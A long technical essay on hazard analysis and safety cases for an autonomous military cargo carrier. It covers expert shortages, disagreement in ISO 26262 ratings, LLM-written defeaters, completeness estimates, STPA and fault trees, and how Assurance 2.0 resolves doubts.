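Another suggestion is to inject faults based on past incidents. Nobody can dismiss real incidents as unrealistic, and they include details that a scenario designer would not have thought of. But in a straight replay, once the new software brakes earlier than the old software did, the recorded images no longer show what the camera would see, and the recorded pedestrian doesn't react to the change. From that point the team depends on a simulator again. Past incidents also don't cover hazards that haven't caused an incident yet.

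Fault injection can test failures that past incidents did not include. In *EAST*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced faults into simulated robot arms performing six tasks under two kinds of learned control, such as delaying the commands to one arm or making it release an object before the receiver was ready. They checked that each fault had occurred, and assessed safety separately from task success. In 82 runs the robot completed its task but violated a safety requirement. A team that counts only the carrier's completed deliveries would miss the same kind of problem. The method exposed the robots to safety challenges about as often as randomly chosen valid faults did, so its main advantages are systematic coverage and better records. Of the 74 applicable combinations of task, control and fault, 63 produced valid evidence.

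Using simulation to find failures avoids much of the difficulty with rare events, because a simulated failure doesn't have to be typical or occur as often as it would in reality. It only has to give the team something to check. If the simulated carrier hits a soldier lying behind a crate, the team can test the real carrier in an afternoon on the track with a dummy and a crate. The team should do this before changing the design. Otherwise it may fix a problem that exists only in the simulator, and the fix may introduce a real one, such as more false alarms.

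A simulated pass is harder to check, since the team would have to look for failures that the simulator can't show. It can still support a narrow claim in conditions where the team has compared the simulator with the real vehicle, such as that the carrier stops in time on dry gravel once its brakes engage. The team needs evidence from the yard to claim that the camera software will detect the soldier in time to engage the brakes, because people, clothing and light vary almost without limit.

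## What if there are too few qualified people?

Adelard's template relies on qualified staff to carry out the hazard analysis (CH1.3), which includes choosing the scenes that go into a simulator and noticing when its results are wrong. The template lists the difficulty of finding such staff as a defeater and suggests training staff and expanding the team as mitigations. Five other rows of the table also rely on qualified staff, so a shortage weakens the mitigations for those defeaters too.

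### What the team has to know

The table uses the carrier and the crouching soldier to show why Bloomfield and colleagues want several kinds of expertise in the team.

| Competence | What this person may know | What this person may overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Safety engineering | How a missed detection leads to a collision, and which controls share a cause | The network can lose the same person for several seconds |
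| The type of machine learning used | Few of the training images show crouching figures | Soldiers crouch behind the carrier to check its tow hook |
| The operating domain | Wet grass lengthens the stopping distance | A confidence value is not a probability |
| Use of the vehicle | People check the tow hook with the motor running | The proximity sensor can't see that spot |

One person seldom knows all of this, because each kind of knowledge takes years of practice and machine learning has several specialisms. An engineer who understands image classifiers may not know how a learned route planner fails. Suppose an army employs 400 safety engineers. One in ten has worked with machine learning, one in five of those with image recognition, and one in four of those with military vehicles. That leaves two people to cover all of the army's projects.

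Bloomfield and colleagues don't say how large the shortage is. Two other papers discuss the resources that safety analysis requires. In *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (2017), Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues considered having a second team check the first team's assumptions, but rejected this as impractical for carmakers because it needs too much time and too many people. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) notes that safety cases and risk assessments can be costly because they need subject experts. Neither paper counts qualified people, and a company may be short of experts simply because it won't pay for them.

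A project team can at least measure its own shortage of qualified people. If the carrier's hazard analysis needs 600 hours from a machine learning specialist, and the only one available can spare eight hours a week, the work will take 75 weeks.

### Three groups, three ratings

Even experienced people can disagree widely about the same hazard. Khastgir and colleagues tested this with ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles. Analysts rate a hazardous event for severity (S, up to 3), exposure (E, up to 4) and controllability (C, up to 3, where 3 is the hardest to control). A table in the standard converts these ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). If all three ratings are at least 1, the result depends only on their sum. A sum of 7 gives A, 8 gives B, 9 gives C and 10 gives D, the most stringent level. A lower sum gives "QM", which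 means ordinary quality management is enough.

Twelve specialists from North America and Europe worked in three groups of four. Eight had joined international committee discussions on the standard. The system they rated was a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 kilometres per hour, an emergency stop button and no steering wheel. Each group had 25 minutes per round to agree on ratings for two events. The researchers reshuffled the groups after rounds 1 and 3. Before round 3, they also handed out rules for scoring severity and controllability.

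| Round | Pod drives into a pedestrian or cyclist | Pod brakes without need |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no rules | A, B, C | QM, A, B |
| 2, new groups, no rules | C, C, QM | QM, A, A |
| 3, same groups, with rules | Three different levels | Three different levels |
| 4, new groups, with rules | Up to two levels apart | A, A, A |

The standard adds no requirements under QM, but at level C it highly recommends, for example, comparing the finished code with the design model test by test. Whether the pod's developer did that work would have depended on which four experts it hired.

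In round 2, all three groups gave the collision the highest severity, so their disagreement was about exposure and controllability. Khastgir and colleagues had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to give it the top rating, but the exposure ratings for the collision varied more than those for severity or controllability. The agreement on braking in round 4 was partly luck. Two groups rated the severity 1 and the third rated it 2, but differences in the other ratings cancelled this out.

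The experiment was small, the groups had little information about the pod, and the standard was written for cars with a driver who can take over. A real team would have weeks for the work, but unlike the workshop groups, it would be under pressure to assign a lower level because that makes development cheaper. Khastgir and colleagues warn that this pressure biases ratings in the industry.

Better rules might bring the ratings closer together without making them correct. Participants were told not to question whether the rules were valid, which Khastgir and colleagues left to later work. Some of the rules look wrong. For example, when an obstacle is less than 6 metres and less than a second away, a pod travelling below 11 kilometres per hour is rated as harder to control than one travelling at 11 to 16.

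### Training people and widening the team

Training time depends on what the person lacks. A machine learning specialist can probably learn to take part in a guide-word session within days. A safety engineer will need much longer to learn to judge whether a set of images has a dangerous gap, since that skill comes from seeing models fail. At first, training also takes time from the few people who are already qualified. The analysis stops if the specialist who can spare eight hours a week spends them teaching.

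Training doesn't remove disagreement either. Khastgir and colleagues cite a study of a method for classifying human error in accidents, where trained analysts were more consistent but still differed significantly from one another and from their own earlier answers. The workshop groups asked for worked examples before using the rules, which seems sensible and would take little effort. If everyone first rates three past events and discusses the differences, they will at least learn that they understand "exposure" differently.

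Adding people to a team helps if they know things the others don't. A fourth safety engineer will probably overlook the tow hook for the same reason the first three did, while a soldier who uses it every day will mention it. The workshop didn't test whether mixed teams find more hazards, because the researchers supplied the hazards and asked only for ratings. It does show that new members can change the ratings, since no group rated the collision QM in round 1 but one did after the reshuffle.

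Each group had to reach a consensus, which hides the disagreement that a mixed team is meant to bring out. The carrier's team could ask members to write down their ratings before any discussion. If four members rate exposure 1, 2, 4 and 4, two may have been thinking of the fenced yard and two of the village. The team can then rate the two places separately. This takes a few minutes and needs no extra people.

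Someone must also decide who counts as qualified. In a new field few people have a long record, and a duty holder who isn't a specialist can't easily tell whether someone is competent or just confident. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that if a panel identified the doubts about a safety case, a duty holder who doubts the panel must also doubt its list. They warn against adding layer upon layer of argument to deal with this.

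A practical test would be more informative than another layer. The project could take the hazard log of an older vehicle, delete ten known causes and see how many a candidate finds. Someone who finds only two should not lead the analysis, even if they hold certificates. Finding nine shows skill with familiar hazards, though not necessarily with those of a learned component.

### Language models that write defeaters

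If specialists are scarce, a large language model might do part of their work. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* argues that this becomes more feasible when a method divides the analysis into small, documented steps that people can check afterwards.

*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) evaluates 171 defeaters that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote from nine fragments of two industrial safety cases. One case has 317 nodes (the boxes in an argument diagram) and covers an adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. The other has 506 nodes and covers the Machine Protection System at CERN, which keeps the beams of the Large Hadron Collider from damaging the machine.

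Reviewers scored how specific each defeater was about what the flaw was, where in the argument it lay and why it mattered. One defeater was that the effectiveness of the cruise control's "black box" sensing was uncertain. It scored 1 out of 2 for "what" because it was vague, 0 for "where" because it didn't identify a claim, and 2 for "why" because it included the explanation that nobody can predict the failures of a system they don't understand.

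Viger (2025), in a talk also called *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation*, reported that about 52% of the defeaters were specific in all three respects and about 5% were beyond repair. However, the developers of the two safety cases, who knew the system, confirmed only 25% as reasonable doubts or real errors. They therefore did not confirm at least half of the fully specific defeaters.

In a separate trial, eight practitioners used the method on safety cases and added about 32% of the generated defeaters. People alone found about 23% of the defeaters and the model alone about 30%, so each found some that the other missed. The practitioners found the model especially useful as a check after their own first pass. Critical Systems Labs, whose staff worked on the research, has since built the method into its safety case software, so an independent replication would be valuable.

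In *CoDefeater*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2024) tested how many known defeaters a model could rediscover. They gave GPT-3.5 one claim at a time, without examples or a description of the system. The claims came from the CERN case, with 103 known defeaters, and from a case about a small drone's battery, with 20. The model fully matched more than half of the 123, partly matched more than a third, and missed 17. It also suggested five reasonable defeaters that the drone's analysts had not recorded, including one in which the drone must repeatedly dodge interference, such as attacking birds. Other suggestions were redundant or far-fetched, such as doubts about budgets.

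The model tended to miss defeaters that question a design choice in the claim. One CERN claim concerns a system that reacts to the loss of a 10-megahertz signal. The human analysts had asked whether this was the right signal to monitor, since a similar one might give a false reading, but the model missed this defeater. The carrier's team should expect the same weakness. Given the claim that the carrier stops when its range finder detects an obstacle, a model may list mud, poor calibration and loose cables but omit the possibility that a range finder is the wrong sensor for finding someone lying in tall grass.

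Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones would probably do better. An earlier experiment by Khakzad Shahandashti and colleagues is less relevant, because it mostly tested GPT-4 Turbo on the notation and gave it no real safety case to criticise. The model averaged 1.4 on a scale from 1 (correct) to 5 (incorrect).

*SAFARI* (2026) tests several frontier models on real hazard analyses from the car industry. The models have to describe hazardous events, rate severity, exposure and controllability, and write safety goals. This is closer to the work a short-staffed team would want to delegate. But such ratings are hard to mark, as the 2017 workshop showed. If three expert groups give three different levels, a model that disagrees with one group may still agree with another.

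### Can software check the defeaters?

People also disagree about the quality of machine-written defeaters. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2025), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, compared two reviewers' scores from Viger's dataset using Cohen's kappa,

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of agreements and pₑ the share expected by chance. For the "why" of the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers agreed on 42 out of 75, or 56%. Chance alone would give about 57%, so kappa is about −0.02. The other five comparisons gave values between 0.15 and 0.44. The figures look worse than they are, because both reviewers gave most defeaters the top score and chance agreement was already high.

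Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to score the "what" and the "why", using mainly defeaters the reviewers agreed on, and tested it on the disputed ones. They report an average F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.84. The same software scored between 0.43 and 0.69 when compared with each reviewer separately.

The higher figure appears to count a match with either reviewer as correct, which is easy to achieve when one reviewer gave a 1 and the other a 2. A rough calculation from the published counts suggests that a program that gave every "why" the top score would match at least one reviewer on 40 of the 42 disputed cruise control defeaters. The trained software gave the top score to 40 of those 42. The software can't yet replace a reviewer. Even perfect scores would measure only how well someone had expressed a doubt, and a specialist would still have to decide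 whether the doubt was justified.

### Does a false defeater cost only time?

Viger argues that a language model's made-up claims do little harm when it writes defeaters. If an engineer asks whether automated braking is safe at night and the model replies that infrared sensors make it safe, the engineer may become falsely confident, even though the vehicle has no such sensors. An invented defeater instead creates false doubt, which leads to excessive caution rather than danger, because an engineer looks into it, finds nothing and moves on. Viger also wants the model to support the engineers' own search, not replace it.

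The argument is sound for a single defeater and a careful reviewer with time to spare, but a team that uses a model because it lacks reviewers doesn't have that time. Viger's dataset has about 19 defeaters per fragment. At that rate, a 60-fragment safety case for the carrier would produce about 1,140, and reviewing them at 15 minutes each would take about 285 hours. If a quarter are reasonable, the team gains one useful doubt per hour of review, which is worthwhile. But the specialist with eight hours a week would need 36 weeks, and would have no time left to watch soldiers use the carrier.

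A tired reviewer may also start rejecting suggestions out of habit, because most of them are not worth pursuing. If the specialist wrongly rejects one in five of the 285 reasonable doubts, 57 of them will be recorded as examined and dismissed. That is worse than never raising them, because the next reviewer will assume that someone has dealt with them.

False doubts can also affect the design. If the team accepts an invented defeater about slow braking and makes the proximity sensor more sensitive, the carrier will make more unnecessary stops, and the truck behind may hit it.

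The most serious problem is probably misplaced trust in coverage. A busy team may assume that a list of 1,140 doubts is exhaustive and not search for itself. It would then miss the doubts that only people found in Viger's trial, and it could miss unstated assumptions like those GPT-3.5 overlooked at CERN. According to Rohlinger and colleagues, Graydon has also objected that some of this research redefines defeaters as hazards or failure conditions rather than flaws in reasoning, and that a generic search for defeaters may not replace safety analysis. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Lehman (2025) of NASA set out to check whether any scientific evidence supported the enthusiasm for such tools.

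Viger's argument doesn't extend to other tasks. A model that rates a hazard's severity too low, or writes a convincing answer to a real defeater, creates the false confidence that Viger wants to avoid. An understaffed team will be tempted to use a model both to rate severity and to answer defeaters.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies less obvious ways an AI-assisted analysis tool can fail. It uses Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method in which analysts ask how each control action could be unsafe. The hazards include a model call that nobody logs, a report that goes out with unresolved errors, and a system description that someone has altered to steer the result. The paper derives 29 principles from the analysis and ties each to a point in the tool's code that enforces it. These checks make the tool's work traceable, but a person who doesn't understand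 the carrier still can't tell whether a logged and validated answer is right.

It is safest for people to search for defeaters and record them before seeing the model's suggestions. The suggestions then can't narrow their thinking, and the team can see what the people and the model each added. To limit the specialist's workload, the team can ask the model only about the claims that the rest of the analysis most depends on, and cap its suggestions at a number the specialist can review properly.

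Having a model write the first draft would save more time, but it could make the shortage worse. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes people who produce good safety cases because they struggle from those who do so despite struggling. If junior engineers come to understand the carrier by struggling with the draft, an army that gives that work to a model will have fewer people in ten years who can review what the model writes.

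## Can the list of hazards and causes be shown to be complete?

A list's length does not show that nothing is missing, whether the list is 1,140 machine-written doubts or a hazard log that a dozen specialists have filled over a year. Adelard's table lists only qualified staff and simulation as mitigations for the two relevant defeaters, that completeness is difficult to justify and that causes are difficult to identify.

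### Why nobody can prove it

A team can prove that its list of hazards and causes is complete if it can enumerate every case. For example, a control panel with ten two-position switches has 1,024 settings, and an engineer can check them all. Nobody has enumerated every case that could arise in a field with soldiers, weather and animals.

Teams often try to build a complete list by describing each situation with yes-or-no features, such as fog, wet grass or a person crouching. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) explains that n independent features give 2ⁿ classes of situation. With 20 features, the carrier's team has just over a million classes, and simulating each for one minute would take two years of computing. Each additional feature doubles the work. Even if the team finishes, it has covered only the features it listed. If nobody listed camouflage netting, covering every class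 provides no evidence about a soldier behind a net.

Published completeness figures have the same limit. *Acquire Driving Scenarios Efficiently* (2023) reports 81.52% completeness for one set of recorded traffic, extrapolating from a fitted curve. The calculation describes each situation only by the speeds at which road users enter and leave it, so a person crouching behind a crate would not change the result.

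Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, ask how many recorded scenarios a team needs before it has probably seen every category at least once. To allow for a category that nobody has seen, they have to assume how often it occurs. By the 3/r rule, where r is that frequency, a category that makes up one in 100,000 encounters takes about 300,000 encounters to find with 95% probability. This helps a team plan how much data to collect, but not choose which frequency to assume.

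A team can still show that it used all reasonable means, as Bloomfield and colleagues ask, and that new findings are becoming rare. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) accepts that full enumeration before operation is infeasible for AI, and argues for safety cases that allow for continuing discovery. Under a checklist in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), authors add an explicit "completeness claim" wherever a step depends on their having identified all relevant cases. For the carrier, one such claim might be that the 43 causes in the hazard log include every credible one. Stating the claim lets reviewers challenge an assumption they might otherwise miss.

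### Finding the causes of one hazard

Suppose the hazard is again that the carrier drives towards a crouching soldier without slowing. Different methods lead analysts to different causes.

HAZOP (a hazard and operability study) is a widely used form of guideword review. SHARD, a version for computer-based systems, has five guidewords. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) adapted them for a robot that holds patients in position during breast X-rays. This table applies the guidewords to the messages that the carrier's camera software sends to its planner.

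| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | No "person ahead" message arrives, although a soldier is crouching there | Few training images show crouching people |
| Commission | The message arrives when nobody is there | A folded tarpaulin resembles a person |
| Early | "Path clear" arrives before the soldier has moved away | The software loses him when he turns sideways |
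| Late | "Person ahead" arrives when the carrier can no longer stop | The onboard computer is overloaded |
| Value | The message gives the wrong distance | The software assumes flat ground, but the track slopes |

A fault tree works backwards from a hazard to its causes. The carrier fails to slow if its brakes fail, or if the camera software misses the soldier and the proximity sensor also fails. Engineers look for minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the hazard. Here they are the brake failure alone, and the camera miss together with the sensor failure. If the brakes fail in one encounter out of 100,000, and the other two events are independent and each have a probability of 1%, the carrier fails to slow in about 11 encounters out of 100,000. Mud that covers both the camera and the sensor would be another cut set, with only one event.

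The tree is good at revealing such shared causes, but it contains only events that somebody put there. An engineer can trace a brake failure down to a leaking seal, but usually can't break down "the camera software misses him" any further, because the network has no smaller parts with functions that an engineer can name.

In systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts first diagram who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback each controller receives. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to withhold it, give it, give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, stop it too soon, or continue it too long. They then look for reasons a controller might act in each dangerous way.

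The carrier stops for a soldier, who crouches at the front bumper to pick up a tool. He is now below the camera's view, so the planner wrongly registers him as gone and issues the command "resume driving", and the carrier moves off. Every component has worked as specified, so a fault tree built from component failures could easily omit this case. A guideword review would find it if someone applied "early" to the command. The team can then require the carrier to stay still until a sensor confirms that the space in front of the bumper is empty.

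Stefanakos and colleagues used SHARD and STPA together on their robot. Many of the hazards they found came from bad timing, premature actions and people misreading the robot's state, rather than from failed components.

Both methods also leave a record, so reviewers can check that the analysts applied every guide word to every signal, or asked every question about every command. This shows completeness only relative to the diagram. If the diagram omits the villagers who wave the carrier through a gate, the analysis will not cover their signals.

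### What the numbers of findings reveal

STPA can produce very long lists. *Application of Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to the Mission Assurance* (Crombie and Byrne, 2023) analyses a language-processing system at The Aerospace Corporation, an American space research organisation. The system reads managers' weekly reports, picks out negative passages as risks, and flags similar risks that affect several customers for a person to review.

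They identified 13 control structures, 69 loss scenarios from unsafe control actions and 86 other loss scenarios, and proposed over 100 mitigations. (The subtotals for the 69 add up to 83, so some scenarios may fall under more than one heading.) One hazard was that managers leave bad news out of their reports. Testing the language model would not reveal this, so they proposed better guidance for the managers.

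The 155 scenarios don't show that the analysis was complete, because the count depends partly on how finely the analysts divide the system. Crombie and Byrne postulated 39 of the scenarios by considering three types of cause for each of the 13 structures. If they had drawn 20 structures, the same procedure would have given 60.

*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) gives a better comparison of methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner trained 21 students in fault trees, STPA, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which works upwards from the ways each component can fail. In three groups of seven, the students derived software safety requirements for a train door controller, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system. Each group used all three methods, each on a different system.

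| Method | Share of all requirements reported | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

STPA found the most, both in total and per minute, though its lead over FMEA was smaller per minute, at about 10%. But the participants were mostly inexperienced in safety analysis, and only one group worked on each combination of method and system.

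Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first column "recall", although nobody knew how many requirements there were to find. The shares add up to 100%, which suggests that the denominator is the sum of the three lists and so would leave out any requirement that all three methods missed. The middle column is more informative, since even the best method missed three in ten of the types found by at least one method.

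More detailed methods of analysis keep finding more hazards. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compares ordinary STPA with a variant that also models the learned component and its development. The variant found hazards that ordinary STPA missed, but it took longer and was more complex. Those extra hazards are a good reason to use the variant for the carrier's camera software, but also a reason to expect that a further refinement would find others.

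### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

ISO 26262, the standard behind the workshop ratings, covers hazards caused by faults. ISO 21448 covers those that arise without a fault, because the design is inadequate for the situation or people misuse the vehicle in foreseeable ways. For example, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes a perception module that misses objects under specific conditions even though its hardware and software work correctly.

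The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, shown here with examples from the carrier.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a soldier walks across the track at noon | Area 2: a soldier crouches with the low sun behind him, and the team knows the camera misses him |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: a goat stands on the track, which nobody considered, but the carrier stops | Area 3: a soldier carries a sheet of plywood that hides his outline, and nobody has thought of this |

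To find area 3 scenarios, the team looks for functional insufficiencies and the triggering conditions that expose them. In the area 2 example, the insufficiency is that the network has learned too little about backlit people, and the triggering condition is low sun. The scenario moved from area 3 to area 2 when the team discovered the problem. A range finder that stops the carrier in any light could move it to area 1. Methods can be combined here too. *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (Graubohm, Loba and colleagues, 2023) used STPA to identify triggering conditions.

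A triggering condition rarely has the same effect in every scenario. *When and How Severely* (2026) reports that noise in a driving model's sensor input became hazardous at different levels in different scenarios, and that a single limit was too strict for four of the six tested. Listing only "sensor noise" is therefore too coarse to show that the team understands the hazard.

*Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk. Counting the scenarios that have left area 3 therefore doesn't show how much the risk has fallen. Discovering 500 rare scenarios may reduce risk less than discovering one that occurs every evening. For scenarios that remain unknown, the standard calls for statistical evidence that the risk is low enough.

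### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Suppose the carrier's log holds 300 hazardous events from the yard, mostly near misses and late stops. The team sorts them into types and finds that 12 types occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next event is of a new type is

s/n = 12/300 = 4%,

where s is the number of types seen once and n the number of events. To see why, pick one of the 300 events at random. The chance that its type doesn't occur among the other 299 is 12 in 300, and the next event should be about as likely to be new as that one was. If a hazardous event occurs every ten hours, the team can expect a new type about every 250 hours.

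Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Rediscovery of Good-Turing estimators via Bayesian nonparametrics* (2014). *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies it to the decision to release software, and describes s/n as a conservative upper bound on the chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect. The estimate is conservative only on average, and in the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, it was too low in 47% of samples. For the carrier, if another ten types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3% to 8%.

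The estimate assumes that past and future events are independent draws from the same mix of places, people, weather and software. For example, events from a yard in July can't support an estimate for a village or for January. Simulated events don't belong in the count either, because a search algorithm determines how often each type occurs.

The team must also define its event types before it starts counting. Merging the 12 single events into six broader types with two events each would reduce the estimate to zero, even though the team had learned nothing new.

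If there is a long tail of rare types, the unseen share shrinks slowly as more events are observed. The unseen 4% could consist of four types that each make up 1% of events, or of 4,000 types that each make up one in 100,000. In the first case, another 300 events would probably reveal most of them and reduce the unseen share to about 0.2%. In the second, the team would discover about 12 new types in those 300 events, and the unseen share would still be almost 4%. Even after 30,000 more events, it would be about 3%.

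The estimate can miss a smaller tail altogether. If very rare types together make up 0.5% of events, there is a 22% chance that none of them appears in a log of 300 events. The estimate would then be zero if every other type had occurred at least twice. The estimate also gives every event the same weight, so it can't be used to predict whether the next new type will be a needless stop or a death.

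Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, warn that a heavy tail of rare hazards could make it too expensive to discover enough unknown hazards before deployment. A hazard that occurs on average once in 100 million miles has about a 37% chance of not appearing in 100 million miles of recorded driving. If there are 100 such hazards, about 37 will remain unseen, and a fleet will meet one of those 37 about every 2.7 million miles.

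### When there is no line of code to blame

Even after the carrier has missed a soldier, the team may not know why. Nobody can trace the miss to one part of the network, because the weights involved also help it recognise standing soldiers. So the team has to look for causes in the training data, the scene and the signals around the network, and test each one by changing one thing and rerunning the system.

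Fault injection deliberately introduces faults into a system to see how it responds. For their robot arm experiments, Tian and colleagues took 107 pieces of evidence about faults from 15 published papers and turned them into eight kinds of intervention. To check these, they ran 1,600 simulations with a fault, each paired with an exact replay and a control run in which the intervention changed nothing. The controls guard against blaming a fault for something that would have happened anyway.

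The carrier's team could freeze the camera image for half a second, or delay the "person ahead" message, and compare the results with those from an undisturbed run. This is a strong test of whether a suspected cause can produce the hazard. But it covers only the faults in the catalogue, and a catalogue drawn from published failures will be weakest on unpublished ones.

Causal analysis starts from a run that has already failed. In *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated car that a neural network steers around obstacles. To explain a crash, they removed obstacles and reran the simulation, without looking inside the network. A "sufficient" explanation is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash by itself, and a "necessary" explanation is a minimal set whose removal prevents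 the crash.

In one example, a car crashes into obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are enough to reproduce the crash, and so are 1, 5 and 6. Removing obstacle 3 alone doesn't prevent the crash, because obstacle 1 has the same effect. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it.

The same could happen with the carrier. Suppose it misses a soldier crouching between a crate and a camouflage net, and either object alone is enough to confuse the network. An engineer testing one change at a time would remove the crate, then put it back and remove the net, see the same failure both times, and wrongly conclude that neither object causes it.

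Yaacov and colleagues use an approximation because testing every combination of objects soon becomes impractical. Twenty objects have over a million subsets. Their model assumes that each object can be removed independently and that the surroundings are the only source of variation. A simulator that gives different results on identical runs would violate the second assumption. The team can use the result to decide which objects to test on the track and what new training images to collect. The result doesn't explain why the network reacts as it does, and it can't reveal a failure that has not yet occurred.

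### Longer lists and monitoring in service

Broader teams and simulation both find hazards that would otherwise be missed, but the longer list can still be far from complete. New findings may become rare because few hazards remain, or because the team has run out of ideas or the simulator has tried every object in its library.

A team can roughly check whether its list is complete by splitting its experts into two groups that work separately. Suppose one group finds 30 causes, the other finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, so that together they have found 36. If the groups are independent, the second group's 24 causes are a fair sample of all the causes, and the first group found three-quarters of that sample. Its 30 causes would then be about three-quarters of the total, which puts the total at 40 and means four are still missing. Ecologists estimate animal populations this way, and software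 engineers have used the method to estimate how many faults inspectors missed. But people with similar training tend to find and miss the same things, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. One group should therefore include the soldiers and technicians who work with the carrier.

No such check removes the doubt about whether the list is complete, which is the main argument for continuing to look for hazards and causes once the system is in service. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448 requires developers to define a process for monitoring vehicles in operation. Koopman and Wagner propose that developers first do as much analysis and testing as practicable and show that they expect the system to be safe enough. Developers would then use operating data to reduce the remaining uncertainty, responding to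 near misses as well as crashes.

This works if warnings are much more common than accidents. Suppose an unknown hazard produces 50 near misses for every collision. The chance that the first event is a near miss is 50/51, or 98%. A team that promptly investigates each new type of event and fixes its cause will usually do so before anyone gets hurt. Real use also provides the events that a Good-Turing estimate needs.

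One objection is that finding hazards after deployment exposes people in the yard to those not yet found. Koopman and Wagner argue that the promise of later fixes doesn't justify a lower standard at the start, and that nobody should deploy a vehicle they suspect is unacceptably dangerous. A company under commercial pressure may deploy one anyway, so someone outside the project should have the power to stop it.

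The carrier must also detect its own near misses. If the camera software never detects the soldier, it won't log the near miss. The team could save a recording whenever the proximity sensor trips and the camera software has detected no one, and ask soldiers to report close calls.

Some hazards may leave nothing in the log until someone is hurt. The soldier at the bumper, for example, might be too low for the camera and too close for the proximity sensor. For hazards like this, the team has to rely on its prior analysis and on the carrier moving off slowly enough for him to get out of the way.

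## When is a defeater resolved, and when may a doubt remain?

A team could keep raising doubts about the carrier forever, so it needs rules for deciding when it has dealt with one. Bloomfield and colleagues set out such rules for Assurance 2.0 in a 2024 report.

### From a doubt to a verdict

Anyone who distrusts part of a safety case can attach a doubt to it, even a vague feeling that something is missing. Before anyone investigates the doubt, the claim it is attached to already counts as unsupported, as does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim that "the carrier is acceptably safe". The team must then either dismiss the doubt as unwarranted or refine it into a specific defeater and investigate that defeater with its own argument and evidence.

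A defeater might be that the engineers tested the carrier's brakes without a load. If the test records show a full load, the team has refuted the defeater and the claim stands. The team can keep the refutation in the case as a comment for later readers who have the same worry. If the records show that the carrier was empty, the team has sustained the defeater and must change the case, for example by repeating the tests. If the new tests go badly, it may have to change the carrier too. If the load was only 5 kilograms short, the team can accept the defeater as a residual doubt and give reasons why it hardly matters. If the records are lost and nobody can tell whether the carrier was loaded, the claim stays unsupported.

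A sustained defeater doesn't usually mean that the claim is false. A loaded carrier may stop in time even though nobody has tested one. But a test in which a loaded carrier overran its limit would contradict the claim itself.

Under the 2024 rules for checking an argument, an accepted doubt counts as false, just as a refuted one does. A case with 40 accepted doubts can therefore look as complete as a case with none. If each of the 40 independently has a 1% chance of being serious, the chance that at least one is serious is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The duty holder needs to see the accepted doubts together, as well as the conclusion.

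### Exact defeaters and defeaters of defeaters

The brake defeater only casts doubt on a claim. An exact defeater is the claim's negation, such as "the carrier will not stop in time", so refuting it proves the claim and sustaining it disproves the claim. Eliminative argumentation uses this kind of defeater. The team lists the reasons the carrier might not stop in time and tries to refute each one. One unrefuted reason sustains the defeater, and refuting every listed reason proves the claim only if the list is complete.

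A team can also refute a defeater with a second defeater, which should target a specific step in the argument for the first. Replying to "the carrier will not stop in time" with "it's false that the carrier will not stop in time" only repeats the original claim that it will.

Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate this with a newly installed electric light. The electrician argues that it works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all sound. A reviewer objects that each of them could work today and fail soon. The electrician refutes the objection about the bulb with evidence that it is a long-life LED. But nobody has investigated the switch or the wiring, so the reviewer's defeater remains unresolved and the claim that the light is sound remains unsupported. The electrician has to extend the original argument to cover the future. In 2024, Assurance 2.0's software could not yet automate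 this kind of refutation.

### One row of the table, from doubt to signature

One defeater is that the likelihood of machine learning failures is hard to quantify. To address this, Adelard suggests using specialists, assuming the worst case and limiting deployment.

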